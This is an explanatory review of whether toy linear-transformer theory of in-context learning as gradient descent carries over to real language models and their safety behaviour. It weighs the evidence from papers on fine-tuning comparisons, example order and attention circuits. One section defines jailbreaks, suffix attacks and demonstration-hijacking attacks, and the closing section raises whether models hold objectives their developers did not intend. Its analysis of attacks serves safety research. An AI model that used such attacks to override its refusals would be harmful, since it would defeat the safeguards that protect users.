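# How far toy in-context regression theory explains safety behaviour in real language models

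## The toy model: a linear transformer that learns regression from its prompt

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, illustrate it with French vocabulary. Given a prompt that pairs *maison* with *house* and *chat* with *cat* and then stops at *chien*, a large language model will supply *dog*. Each pair is a *demonstration*, and the unanswered input at the end is the *query*. OpenAI's GPT-3 made the ability famous in 2020. According to the review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the ability was not apparent in smaller models.

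The same ability creates a safety problem. If a few examples can teach a model to translate, a few bad examples may teach it something its developers did not want, and may lead it to drop a refusal they had trained into it. Since 2024 several groups have tried to explain such failures with the mathematics of a far smaller model, a transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) simplified until its output can be written as a one-line formula. Its input is pairs of numbers rather than text. One can calculate exactly how a corrupted example affects it, which nobody can do for a commercial chatbot. Whether the result carries over to the chatbot depends a good deal on how the small model works.

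### Regression inside a prompt

Garg and colleagues wanted to know whether a model can learn a new task from its prompt or only looks up one it was trained on. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a model trained on a large part of the internet, so they designed a task for which they controlled all the training data.

For each prompt, a program draws a new vector w of d random numbers. It then draws inputs x_1, …, x_N, also vectors of d random numbers, and labels each with the dot product y_i = w·x_i (multiply the matching entries and add up the results). The prompt contains the pairs (x_i, y_i) and a query input x_q, and the model must output w·x_q. Because w is new each time and never appears in the prompt, the model can do well only by extracting w, or something as good as w, from the pairs. Statisticians call this problem linear regression.

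The main experiment used a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 family with 9.5 million parameters, trained only on prompts of this kind and not on text. The inputs had 20 dimensions. With 20 pairs in the prompt, the model's squared error divided by the dimension was 0.02, and with 40 pairs it was 0.0006. Ordinary least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error at 20 pairs. Memorisation does not explain the model's result, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors used in training would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt.

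A 12-layer network is too tangled for exact analysis, so theorists kept the task and shrank the network.

### The layer and its formula

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the prompt. For a given position it computes a score against every other position, and a function called softmax then makes the scores positive and makes them add up to one. The output is an average weighted by those scores. A *linear transformer* leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores, which may be negative and may add up to anything. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, write the prompt as a matrix with one column per pair, and a zero where the query's label should go:

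```
E = | x_1  x_2  …  x_N  x_q |
    | y_1  y_2  …  y_N   0  |
```

A single linear attention layer turns this matrix into

```
f(E) = E + W_PV · E · (Eᵀ · W_KQ · E) / N
```

The matrix W_KQ sets the scores, W_PV determines what each column contributes, and training adjusts both. The prediction is the bottom-right entry of the output, the slot that held the zero in the input.

After training, W_KQ has a matrix Γ⁻¹ in its top-left block, W_PV has a 1 in its bottom-right corner, and every other entry is zero (the two matrices also carry scale factors, which cancel). The rest is bookkeeping. The score of column i against the query is x_i·Γ⁻¹x_q, which involves only the inputs. The contribution of column i is y_i, because W_PV discards the rest of the column. Multiply the two, add up over the columns and divide by N:

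```
prediction = x_q · Γ⁻¹ · (1/N) Σ y_i x_i

where  Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I
```

The query's column adds nothing because its label slot holds a zero. In the second line, Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, tr Λ is the sum of its diagonal entries (the total variance), and I is the identity matrix. The N inside Γ is the number of pairs in each training prompt. A test prompt may contain a different number, M, in which case the average runs over M pairs but Γ remains fixed.

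*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reading of such a layer as gradient descent. Gradient descent is the standard way to fit a model to data. It starts from a guess and takes a step in the direction in which the error falls fastest. Let v be a guess at w, and let the error on the prompt's pairs be (1/2N) Σ (v·x_i − y_i)². At v = 0, the downhill direction is (1/N) Σ y_i x_i. One step in that direction, with the matrix Γ⁻¹ in place of the usual single step size, gives v = Γ⁻¹ (1/N) Σ y_i x_i. The dot product of this v with the query is the layer's formula. Mathematicians call such a step *preconditioned*, because the matrix stretches it in some directions and shortens it in others.

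The two calculations give the same number for every prompt, although nothing in the layer stores v or takes a derivative. We could equally well describe the formula as a vote in which each demonstration's label counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query. This description is often more useful for thinking about corrupted examples.

To see where Γ comes from, let S be (1/N) Σ x_i x_iᵀ, the covariance of the inputs in one prompt. Since y_i = w·x_i, the sum (1/N) Σ y_i x_i equals Sw. Suppose the layer predicts x_q·A·Sw for some fixed matrix A, while the true value is x_q·w. The squared error, averaged over all prompts, is smallest when A times the average of S² equals the average of S. For Gaussian inputs, the average of S is Λ and the average of S² is ΛΓ, so A = Γ⁻¹. If the inputs in every prompt had covariance exactly Λ, the best A would be Λ⁻¹ and the layer's predictions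 would be exact. Γ has extra terms because prompts are short and S varies from one to the next.

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that no other setting of the layer's weights does better on this task. Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches this setting from a suitable starting point, even though the training problem is not convex and training could in principle get stuck at worse weights. In *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved the corresponding optimality result for labels with added random noise.

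### A prompt with four demonstrations

In an example with d = 2, the hidden vector is w = (2, −1). The prompt has four demonstrations and the query x_q = (2, 1), whose true answer is 2·2 − 1·1 = 3.

| Input x_i | Label y_i | x_i·x_q | Label times x_i·x_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The last column sums to 9, which divided by N = 4 gives 2.25. Suppose the layer was trained on four-pair prompts whose inputs had identity covariance, meaning each coordinate had variance one and was independent of the other. Then Γ is 1 + 1/4 + 2/4 = 1.75 times the identity, and the prediction is 2.25/1.75, or about 1.29. The correct answer is 3, which least squares would recover exactly using only two of the four demonstrations.

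The shortfall has two parts. The drop from 3 to 2.25 is specific to this prompt, whose four inputs are slightly smaller than typical draws, with S equal to 0.75 times the identity. Γ causes the drop from 2.25 to 1.29, and it would shrink the prediction on any prompt. This damping lowers the error on average. Over random four-pair prompts in two dimensions, a layer that always output zero would have a mean squared error of 2. An undamped step, with Γ replaced by the identity, reduces that to 1.5, and the damped step reduces it to about 0.86. Four random inputs are a noisy sample, and a full-sized step overshoots badly often enough that a shorter one is more accurate on average. Ahn and colleagues describe the trace term as a regulariser, which holds estimates back when data are scarce. The term grows as the examples get fewer and as their variance rises.

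More demonstrations at test time remove only part of the shrinkage. With a million pairs, S is almost exactly the identity, but Γ is still 1.75, so the same layer's prediction climbs only to 3/1.75, or about 1.71. Zhang and colleagues show that, in general, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M as the test prompt grows, down to a floor of order 1/N² that only longer training prompts can lower. In the 20 dimensions that Garg and colleagues used, with prompts of 40 pairs, Γ would be 1.525 and the layer would return on average about two thirds of the right answer. Their 12-layer transformer is almost exact at that length. Their baselines included a close relative of the one-layer rule, the plain average of y_i x_i, which did far worse than the trained model.

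The layer is also sensitive to changes in input scale, because its Γ encodes the spread of the inputs it trained on. If every input in a long test prompt is doubled, including the query, S quadruples but Γ doesn't change, so the prediction is four times too large. Least squares avoids this error by computing the matrix it needs afresh from each prompt. A single linear layer can't do this because, as Mahankali and colleagues point out, the computation requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, and the layer's output is too simple a function of those inputs to contain an inverse. Zhang and colleagues found larger transformers with softmax more robust to shifts of this kind, especially after training on varied inputs, which is an early sign that the toy model and larger transformers can behave differently.

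### Three claims that often run together

"Transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

1. *The construction claim*: some setting of a transformer's weights makes it carry out gradient descent on the examples in its prompt.
2. *The training claim*: a transformer that trains on regression prompts ends up with such weights.
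3. *The pretrained-model claim*: a language model that trains on ordinary text learns from its prompt in this way.

The construction claim is true, and readers can check it with the algebra above. It also extends to deeper models. Ahn and colleagues show that a stack of L linear layers with suitable weights takes L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. But a construction shows only what an architecture can express, and many other settings of the weights would compute something else.

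The training claim is now a theorem for one linear layer, but von Oswald and colleagues tested it experimentally before it was proved. They trained a single layer on prompts with 10 pairs in 10 dimensions, built a second layer by hand to perform one gradient step, and compared the two on 10,000 new tasks. The predictions agreed almost perfectly. The researchers then averaged the two layers' weights, after correcting for scale, and the resulting layer performed just as well. Averaging would probably have hurt performance if the layers used unrelated algorithms that happened to agree on the test tasks. When the researchers moved the inputs outside the training range, both layers got worse together.

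Linear transformers with several layers outperform plain gradient descent, and von Oswald and colleagues could match the trained model only after correcting their algorithm to also transform the inputs at each step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) places deeper models closer to second-order methods, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope and need far fewer steps. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) built corrupted prompts that make a linear transformer give wrong answers, and found that they mostly failed against GPT-2-style models trained on the same regression task. Corrupted prompts also transferred poorly between GPT-2-style models and least squares. A GPT-2-style model's answers therefore resemble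 those of least squares on ordinary prompts but not on corrupted ones, so the model computes neither least squares nor a single gradient step. Rezaee (2026) makes the same distinction for the whole field in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of language models applied to structured data, noting that a model can reproduce the outputs of a specialised method without performing its computation.

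The results above don't establish the claim about pretrained models, which is the one that matters for safety. The original paper presented it as a hypothesis about transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence, which include language models, with findings expected to explain "only a limited part of a complex process". After tests on a real language model, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, call the equivalence an open hypothesis. They also think it is misleading to use the same name for what the regression models and language models do. The regression models train on prompts of exactly the form they will later face, a run of pairs and then a query, whereas a language model trains to predict the next word of ordinary text and acquires in-context learning as a by-product.

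*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis that surveys the theory, compares two rival accounts of in-context learning. On the *optimisation view*, the model runs something like gradient descent as it reads the prompt. On the *Bayesian view*, it infers from the prompt which of the tasks it already knows applies. The toy model is the best-understood case of in-context learning, but it fits both views and so can't be used to decide between them. Mahankali and colleagues show that training pushes the layer's implied weight vector as close as possible to the answer of ridge regression, a damped form of least squares that is also the exact Bayesian answer for this task. The closest that one linear layer can get is the single shrunken gradient step.

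### From regression to refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets such a model to give a response it was trained not to give. A *suffix attack* is a jailbreak that appends a string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to a harmful request. A search program picks the string to make a compliant answer more likely. *Adversarial training* is training on attacked inputs so that the model behaves correctly under attack. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a version for language models in which one part of the objective rewards refusing attacked requests and the other rewards answering normal requests normally, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a judge, usually another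 model or a fixed rule, marks as producing a harmful response.

That rate depends on the judge and on which attacks the evaluators tried. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its guidance on attacks against AI systems that current evaluations may understate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could achieve.

In a *hijacking attack*, the attacker changes the prompt's examples to force one specific output, whereas a jailbreak succeeds with any unsafe response. Anwar and colleagues compare this difference to the one between targeted and untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Hijacking is easy to represent in the toy model because the output is a number, so the attacker can choose a target value. In the four-demonstration prompt above, changing one label is enough to move the prediction to any value. Jailbreaks are harder to represent because the toy model lacks so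 much of what they involve.

Softmax may be the toy model's least serious omission. In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2025) proved that for Gaussian inputs a single softmax layer approaches a linear one as the prompt grows, and that the resemblance persists throughout training. The one-layer regression theory therefore extends to softmax when prompts are long enough. The proof doesn't cover short prompts or deep networks, and they note that softmax attention performs markedly better than linear attention in practice.

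Real transformers alternate attention with small feed-forward networks, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that with an MLP in front of the attention layer, the same gradient step can fit curves, because it works on transformed inputs. The theory can therefore include an MLP in principle, but it loses its simple formula because the result depends on what the MLP has learnt.

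The toy model's inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, whereas words are discrete and depend heavily on their neighbours. An attacker on the toy model may choose any real number, while an attacker on a language model must choose from a finite vocabulary. Fu and colleagues try to narrow this gap by limiting how far each input can move. This is reasonable, but choosing any point near a Gaussian vector is still very different from choosing a list of tokens.

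The toy model differs most from real chat models in safety training and refusal. It is trained in one stage on one objective, while a chat model first learns to predict text and then learns to decline some requests. A jailbreak exploits the conflict between these two stages. The toy model has no harmful queries and no way to refuse. It always returns a number, and its error is the distance between that number and the right one. Using this error to predict an attack success rate requires assuming that a larger squared error corresponds to more frequent harmful answers, which the theorems do not establish.

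Ahn and colleagues cite work in which common training algorithms behaved similarly on linear transformers doing regression and practical transformers learning language. This supports using the toy model, despite its simplicity, to study how training proceeds, but does not directly support using it to predict what a trained chatbot will refuse.

### How to test a prediction from the toy

Four questions separate a prediction that carries over from one that only seems to.

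1. *Did anyone measure the same quantity in a pretrained language model?* A theorem about squared error and an experiment on refusals can both be correct and have little to do with each other. Where the experiment used a stand-in, the link between the stand-in and the original needs its own evidence.
2. *Did the direction hold?* If the theory has a quantity rising, it should rise. This is a low bar. The toy predicts that more demonstrations reduce error, and so would almost any account of learning from examples.
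3. *Did the predicted formula hold?* The toy gives rates as well as directions: error that falls as 1/M with the length of the test prompt, down to a floor that depends on the length of the training prompts. A measured curve with a different exponent, or with no floor, would count against it even if the curve sloped the right way.
4. *Did the experiment exclude rival explanations?* A longer prompt contains more examples, but it also takes the model further from the lengths it saw in safety training and puts more text between the developer's instructions and the query. If harmful answers become more common as a prompt grows, any of these could be the reason, and an experiment that varies only length cannot tell them apart.

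## Do pretrained language models learn from prompts by gradient descent?

The toy model takes one step of gradient descent on a weight vector v that exists only in the algebra. A real language model could resemble it in either of two ways. It might contain a small internal model, like v, and fit it to the demonstrations during the forward pass (the run through the layers that produces an output). Or the demonstrations might change its behaviour as *fine-tuning* on them (further training of its own weights) would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, call the fine-tuning version the strong correspondence and complain that researchers use "gradient descent" for both. Much of the evidence from real language models concerns the fine-tuning version rather than the small internal model that the toy theory describes.

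### Rewriting the prompt as a weight change

The best-known case for the optimisation view in real models comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* They start from an old fact about a linear layer trained by gradient descent. Each training example changes the layer's weights by e_i x_iᵀ, the product of an error signal e_i and the example's input x_i. The trained layer's response to a new input x is then

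```
(W_0 + Σ e_i x_iᵀ) x  =  W_0 x + Σ e_i (x_i·x)
```

The last sum is linear attention, with x_i·x as the score of position i and e_i as its contribution. Dai and colleagues run the identity backwards. They drop the softmax from a language model's attention and separate the demonstration tokens from the rest:

```
output = (W_zero-shot + ΔW) q

where  ΔW = Σ (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)ᵀ   over the demonstration tokens
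```

Here q is the current token's query vector, W_K is the matrix used to compute the other tokens' scores against q, and W_V is the matrix used to compute their contributions. W_zero-shot is the weight matrix the layer would apply without demonstrations. The demonstrations act like a change to these weights, and Dai and colleagues call the vectors W_V x_i "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct once the softmax is removed, but it doesn't justify the name. In a trained layer, e_i measures how far an output was from its target, whereas W_V x_i is a token's vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. That product is an error signal in the toy model, because the label y_i equals the error of a guess of zero. The identity doesn't show that it is an error signal in a language model, whose W_V comes from training on ordinary text.

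Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found an identity that survives the softmax. They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query alone, and a′ the output when the context is present. The MLP computes Wa′. It would compute the same thing from a, without the context, if W changed by

```
ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / |a|²
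```

Multiplying this matrix by a gives W(a′ − a), so (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. If W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 2), then ΔW has a single non-zero entry, a 2 in the bottom-left corner, and W + ΔW sends (1, 0) to (1, 2). The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector, and it is the smallest change (by the sum of squared entries) that gives this result. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, the patched and ordinary computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar identity for the kind of block that Google's Gemma models use.

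This theorem correctly describes what context does to a block, but we can infer very little about learning from it. Just as one can always get from a number p to a number q by adding q − p, the identity holds for any prompt, even one with no examples, and for a network with random weights. The patch also depends on the query, so each question needs its own, whereas fine-tuning produces one set of weights for every later question. Dherin and colleagues could approximate the many patches with a single fixed one, but only in a one-layer model trained on regression.

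Dherin and colleagues also add the context one token at a time and write the resulting sequence of weights as gradient descent. As they acknowledge, this form follows from algebra alone. For any change G from one set of weights to the next, a gradient step of size h on the loss L(W) = −trace(GᵀW)/h produces that change, so even a random walk through the space of weights could be written this way. To show descent on a useful loss, one has to specify the loss beforehand, such as the squared error on the demonstrations, and show that the updates reduce it. They do this for linear attention with hand-chosen weights, which recovers von Oswald and colleagues' construction. They also found that in regression-trained transformers the implicit updates lowered test error much as fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions. These results support the construction and training claims, but none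 of them involves a model trained on text.

### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models trained on text, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text-classification datasets. They put up to 32 demonstrations in each model's prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned the model on the same demonstrations in the same order, one step per example, changing only the matrices that produce attention's keys and values. They compared prompting with fine-tuning in four ways.

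| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Similarity of the changes to attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention over the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention over the demonstrations | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

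A "correction" is a query that the model gets wrong with no examples but right once it has examples, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. In-context learning answered so many queries correctly that its high overlap with fine-tuning's corrections is less striking. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model answered 92.7% of all queries correctly from its prompt, including 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrected. Fine-tuning on the same examples reached only 73.9%, not far above the 70.5% that the model scored with no examples. If prompting is a form of fine-tuning, the gap of almost 19 points between the two methods needs explaining.

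Dai and colleagues offer further support from an experiment with *momentum*, a running average of past gradients that optimisers often use. They added a similar average of past values to attention and trained a 350-million-parameter model with it. Average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. But momentum also makes attention favour recent tokens, which they note is known to help language models, so this could explain the gain without the optimisation view.

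Deutch and colleagues repeated the similarity measurements on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the comparison of attention outputs. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the original output, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose that prompting and fine-tuning each add a random vector to the original output z, and that the two vectors are unrelated and each √3 times as long as z. Both new outputs are then twice as long as z, so scaling them to the same length as z halves the copy of z in each. Subtracting z then leaves minus half of z in both differences, which alone gives a similarity of 0.25, higher than either of the reported averages. Without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

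They also tried a better baseline than random noise: the same architecture with random weights. This untrained model can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows to fine-tuning must have another cause. On the corrected measure of attention outputs, the trained and untrained models both averaged 0.09 over five datasets. On a corrected measure of attention over the query's tokens, the trained model scored higher, at 0.22 against 0.15, mostly because of one dataset. Training may therefore add some resemblance to fine-tuning in where the model attends. But the similarity of outputs, which bears more directly on the model's answers, is no evidence for the optimisation view.

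In-context learning and fine-tuning also differ in how information flows between layers. When a model reads a prompt, the change in any layer depends only on the layers below it. In fine-tuning, a layer's update depends on error signals from the layers above, which a forward pass can't imitate directly. Deutch and colleagues built a variant of gradient descent without this dependence. It turns each layer's output into a prediction of the next word, measures the error there and updates that layer alone. Average similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for attention over the query's tokens. This gives a little support to the reply that in-context learning resembles a more local kind of descent. The scores are still low, however, and the variant also makes larger updates, which Deutch and colleagues could not rule out as the cause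 of the improvement.

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning by looking at whole output distributions instead of internal vectors. They used Meta's LLaMA-7B, four datasets and between one and eight demonstrations. They fine-tuned either the entire model or only the value matrix of a single layer, where the regression studies suggest an internal model might sit. For each query, they counted how many of the ten most probable tokens the versions shared. Outputs from prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders agreed with each other more than with the outputs of any fine-tuned model. On AGNews, a news-topic dataset, fine-tuning on eight examples reached 42% accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%, about what in-context learning achieves with far fewer.

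This experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over at most eight examples, which risks overfitting, while Dai and colleagues made a single pass. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training, and most of those pairs had little overlap too. If two runs of gradient descent don't match on this measure, a mismatch with in-context learning can't show that in-context learning is a different process. Shen and colleagues also couldn't search every subset of weights for a hidden internal model, so the version of the optimisation view that proposes one remains largely untested.

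### Missing zeros and the order of examples

Shen and colleagues also checked whether real models have weights like those von Oswald and colleagues built by hand. In that construction, the key and query matrices contain a few ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. At LLaMA-7B's embedding size of 4,096, that would mean 4,096 ones among some 67 million entries, or more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. In GPT-J, another language model, the weights kept changing during a stretch of training when in-context accuracy on AGNews stayed nearly the same, so the ability doesn't depend on one exact setting of the weights.

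These observations show that LLaMA doesn't contain the textbook construction, but it could still compute the same thing, because a change of coordinates would make the construction's zeros nonzero without changing the computation. The step size raises a stronger objection. It has to be divided by the number of demonstrations, N, and Shen and colleagues ask how a language model would obtain that number. In the toy layer, the division by N is built into the architecture.

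Example order gives a cleaner test. The single-layer toy model adds up one term per demonstration, so shuffling the demonstrations can't change its answer. This prediction fails for real models. According to the survey of earlier work in *Order Matters* (2025), reordering the same examples can move GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and on some tasks a bad order leaves a model close to guessing.

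Shen and colleagues argue that if in-context learning were equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples would affect both in the same way. Order has no effect on full-batch gradient descent, because it averages over all the examples before each step. They gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders and found that the output probabilities varied, so the model was not doing full-batch descent on the examples.

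Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter when descent processes examples one at a time, as in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues had partly anticipated this by testing SGD and Adam, two common optimisers that can update after each example or small group. They found in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than either. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because a sequential optimiser's sensitivity to order depends on its step size. Order could also matter because each token in a GPT-style model can attend only to earlier ones, so the model's internal representation of the fifth demonstration already depends on the four before it. Even a learning rule that ignores order would give order-dependent answers if it worked on those representations. The experiment therefore rules out full-batch descent on the raw demonstrations, but not other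 optimisers.

### Prompts that carry scores

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the optimisation view to prompts that contain scores instead of labels. Such a prompt lists several earlier outputs for one task, each with a numerical score, and includes a request for an output that would score higher. The natural comparison is with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, makes a sampled output more likely if its reward is above average and less likely if it is below.

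Kaneko and Baldwin choose weights for a linear attention layer so that each example's attention score equals its grade r_i. Let y_i be the vector that represents output i, and h the model's internal state. The attention layer and the REINFORCE step are then

```
attention:   h + (η/N) Σ r_i y_i
REINFORCE:   h + (η/N) Σ (r_i − r̄) W_out (y_i − ȳ)
```

where η is the step size, r̄ is the average grade, ȳ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities, and W_out is the map from internal states to outputs. The formulas coincide under two conditions. The grades must average zero, which makes the ȳ term cancel, and W_out must be the identity. Real models do not meet the condition on W_out, and the experiments used raw grades. Kaneko and Baldwin accordingly claim a structural analogy and not an equivalence.

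The experiments used five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and gave them eight scored outputs per prompt. The tasks were reading comprehension, mathematics and two sets of jailbreak prompts, which were scored by attack success. The correlation between an output's score and the rise in its log-probability was 0.44 to 0.74 overall, and 0.44 to 0.68 on the jailbreak sets. Correlations between score and attention averaged 0.29 to 0.43 across layers. The cosine similarity between the models' probability shifts and one step of REINFORCE on the same samples was above 0.45 in every case (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

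Shuffling the scores reduced their correlation with output probability to about zero, which Kaneko and Baldwin take as evidence that the scores cause the effect. But their prompts list the examples in ascending order of score, so the best output always comes last. A model that only favoured recent text would produce the original correlation, and would lose it when the scores were shuffled but the examples stayed in place. Two other results suggest that recency doesn't fully explain the effect. Prompts without scores gave much weaker correlations, and erasing the internal representations of the score tokens in the later layers removed much of the effect, so these models do use scores. The agreement with REINFORCE is less specific, since any process that raises the probability of high-scoring outputs more than that of low-scoring ones will point in a broadly similar direction.

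### What the attention heads do

Other research looks for the parts of the model that let it learn from prompts. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which run in parallel and compute their own attention scores. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to whatever followed it. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. A *function vector* is a compact internal representation of a task, such as translating into French. Researchers extract it by averaging the outputs of particular heads over many prompts for that task. Adding it to the model's internal state can let the model do the task without demonstrations.

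In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with 10 demonstrations each. Disabling the function-vector heads cut accuracy sharply. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more damage than disabling random ones, as long as the function-vector heads stayed intact. Earlier work had credited induction heads with in-context learning largely because it used a different measure, the improvement in next-word prediction between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and induction heads do matter for that measure. The two mechanisms are also related, since many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in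 training and later change. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a further type, symbolic induction heads, whose outputs also behave like function vectors.

The most complete account so far is Gao and Gao's *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026). They studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that sort sentences into two classes with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant. About twenty heads in the middle layers write each sentence's class into the position of the label that follows it. At the query, about ninety heads in later layers compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. In one model, replacing the outputs of twenty of these later heads with their outputs from a prompt with different demonstrations reproduced 60% of the change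 in the answer that the different demonstrations caused. Gao and Gao call the process a lookup with "no step that resembles a gradient update".

Their work also gives a more concrete explanation of order effects. The reading heads favour recent labels, while about two dozen other heads counteract this by suppressing the label that came last. The two effects don't fully cancel, and reordering the examples shifted the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts.

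A lookup and a gradient step are more alike than these descriptions suggest. The toy layer's single gradient step is also a similarity-weighted vote, which is recognisably what Gao and Gao found. The two differ when a model takes a second step. Gradient descent then corrects the remaining error, so a demonstration that the model already predicts well should count for less, an adjustment that a lookup does not make. The studies above did not test for this difference in a language model, although it would distinguish the two accounts better than similarity scores do.

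Even viewed as a vote, the real mechanism differs from the toy formula. Gao and Gao's models retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, but 96% of the time with six, because a signal that some label has repeated switches on the lookup. The toy layer has no such switch. The reading heads also divide a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, so each new example reduces the attention given to the others. The circuit covers short sentences, two classes and up to twelve demonstrations, and it may not describe how models follow instructions or write long answers. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls how in-context learning works a subject of active debate.

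### When the labels are random

Gradient descent learns from labels, so its predictions should get worse when the labels are wrong. If the toy model's labels were random, the average of y_i x_i would contain no signal and its predictions would be noise. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) gave language models classification prompts with random labels in place of the correct ones, and accuracy fell only slightly. The demonstrations still showed the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. The small drop is hard to reconcile with any account in which the model fits the pairs in its prompt. It fits the Bayesian view better, since a model that can already classify sentiment only needs to recognise that sentiment is the task.

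The result doesn't extend to every prompt. In Gao and Gao's main experiments the labels are invented words, so the model can get the mapping only from the demonstrations. When they used meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", they could split the model's preference for the right answer into two parts of similar size. On a logarithmic scale, the part that followed the demonstrations was about 2.7 to 2.9, and the part that followed the meaning of the words was about 2.2 to 2.7. Random labels would remove the first part and leave the second, which may often be enough for a correct answer. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise treats the model's answer as a choice between the classifier it has without examples and the one its demonstrations induce, while *In-Context Fixation* (2026) examines cases where the demonstrated labels override meaning.

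### Which claim each result supports

| Result | Claim it bears on | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues: attention as a weight update | Construction | True without softmax, but the updates need not be error signals |
| Dai and colleagues: similarity to fine-tuning | Pretrained-model | Very weak support, since untrained models score about as high on attention outputs |
| Dherin and colleagues: rank-one identity | Construction and training | Both, in regression settings; nothing about learning from text |
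| Kaneko and Baldwin: scored prompts | Construction and pretrained-model | An exact construction in a special case; real models shift in a similar direction |
| Shen and colleagues: example order | Pretrained-model | Evidence against full-batch descent |
| Deutch and colleagues: direction of information flow | Pretrained-model | Evidence against ordinary fine-tuning; a layer-by-layer version remains possible |
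| Gao and Gao: lookup circuit | Pretrained-model | A rival mechanism for simple classification |
| Min and colleagues: random labels | Pretrained-model | Evidence against fitting the examples, where the task is familiar |

The construction and training claims are sound, but there is little evidence for the claim about pretrained models. The fine-tuning version of that claim is probably false. The version with a small internal model is harder to dismiss, mainly because nobody has found a good way to look for such a model inside a language model.

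We therefore can't apply a theorem about gradient descent to a chatbot's safety behaviour by assuming that the chatbot learns from prompts by gradient descent. Some predictions may not need that assumption. For example, if a harmful demonstration has more influence when it resembles the query, a similarity-weighted vote is enough to explain it. Predictions about step sizes or rates of convergence rely on much more of the toy model, and they need direct measurements in language models.

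## Does the optimisation view show that language models have goals of their own?

An optimisation procedure has an objective, which is a quantity that it increases or decreases. If a language model runs one while it processes a prompt, the model contains an objective that its developers did not write down. This connects the toy results to an older worry in AI safety that training might produce a system with a goal other than the intended one.

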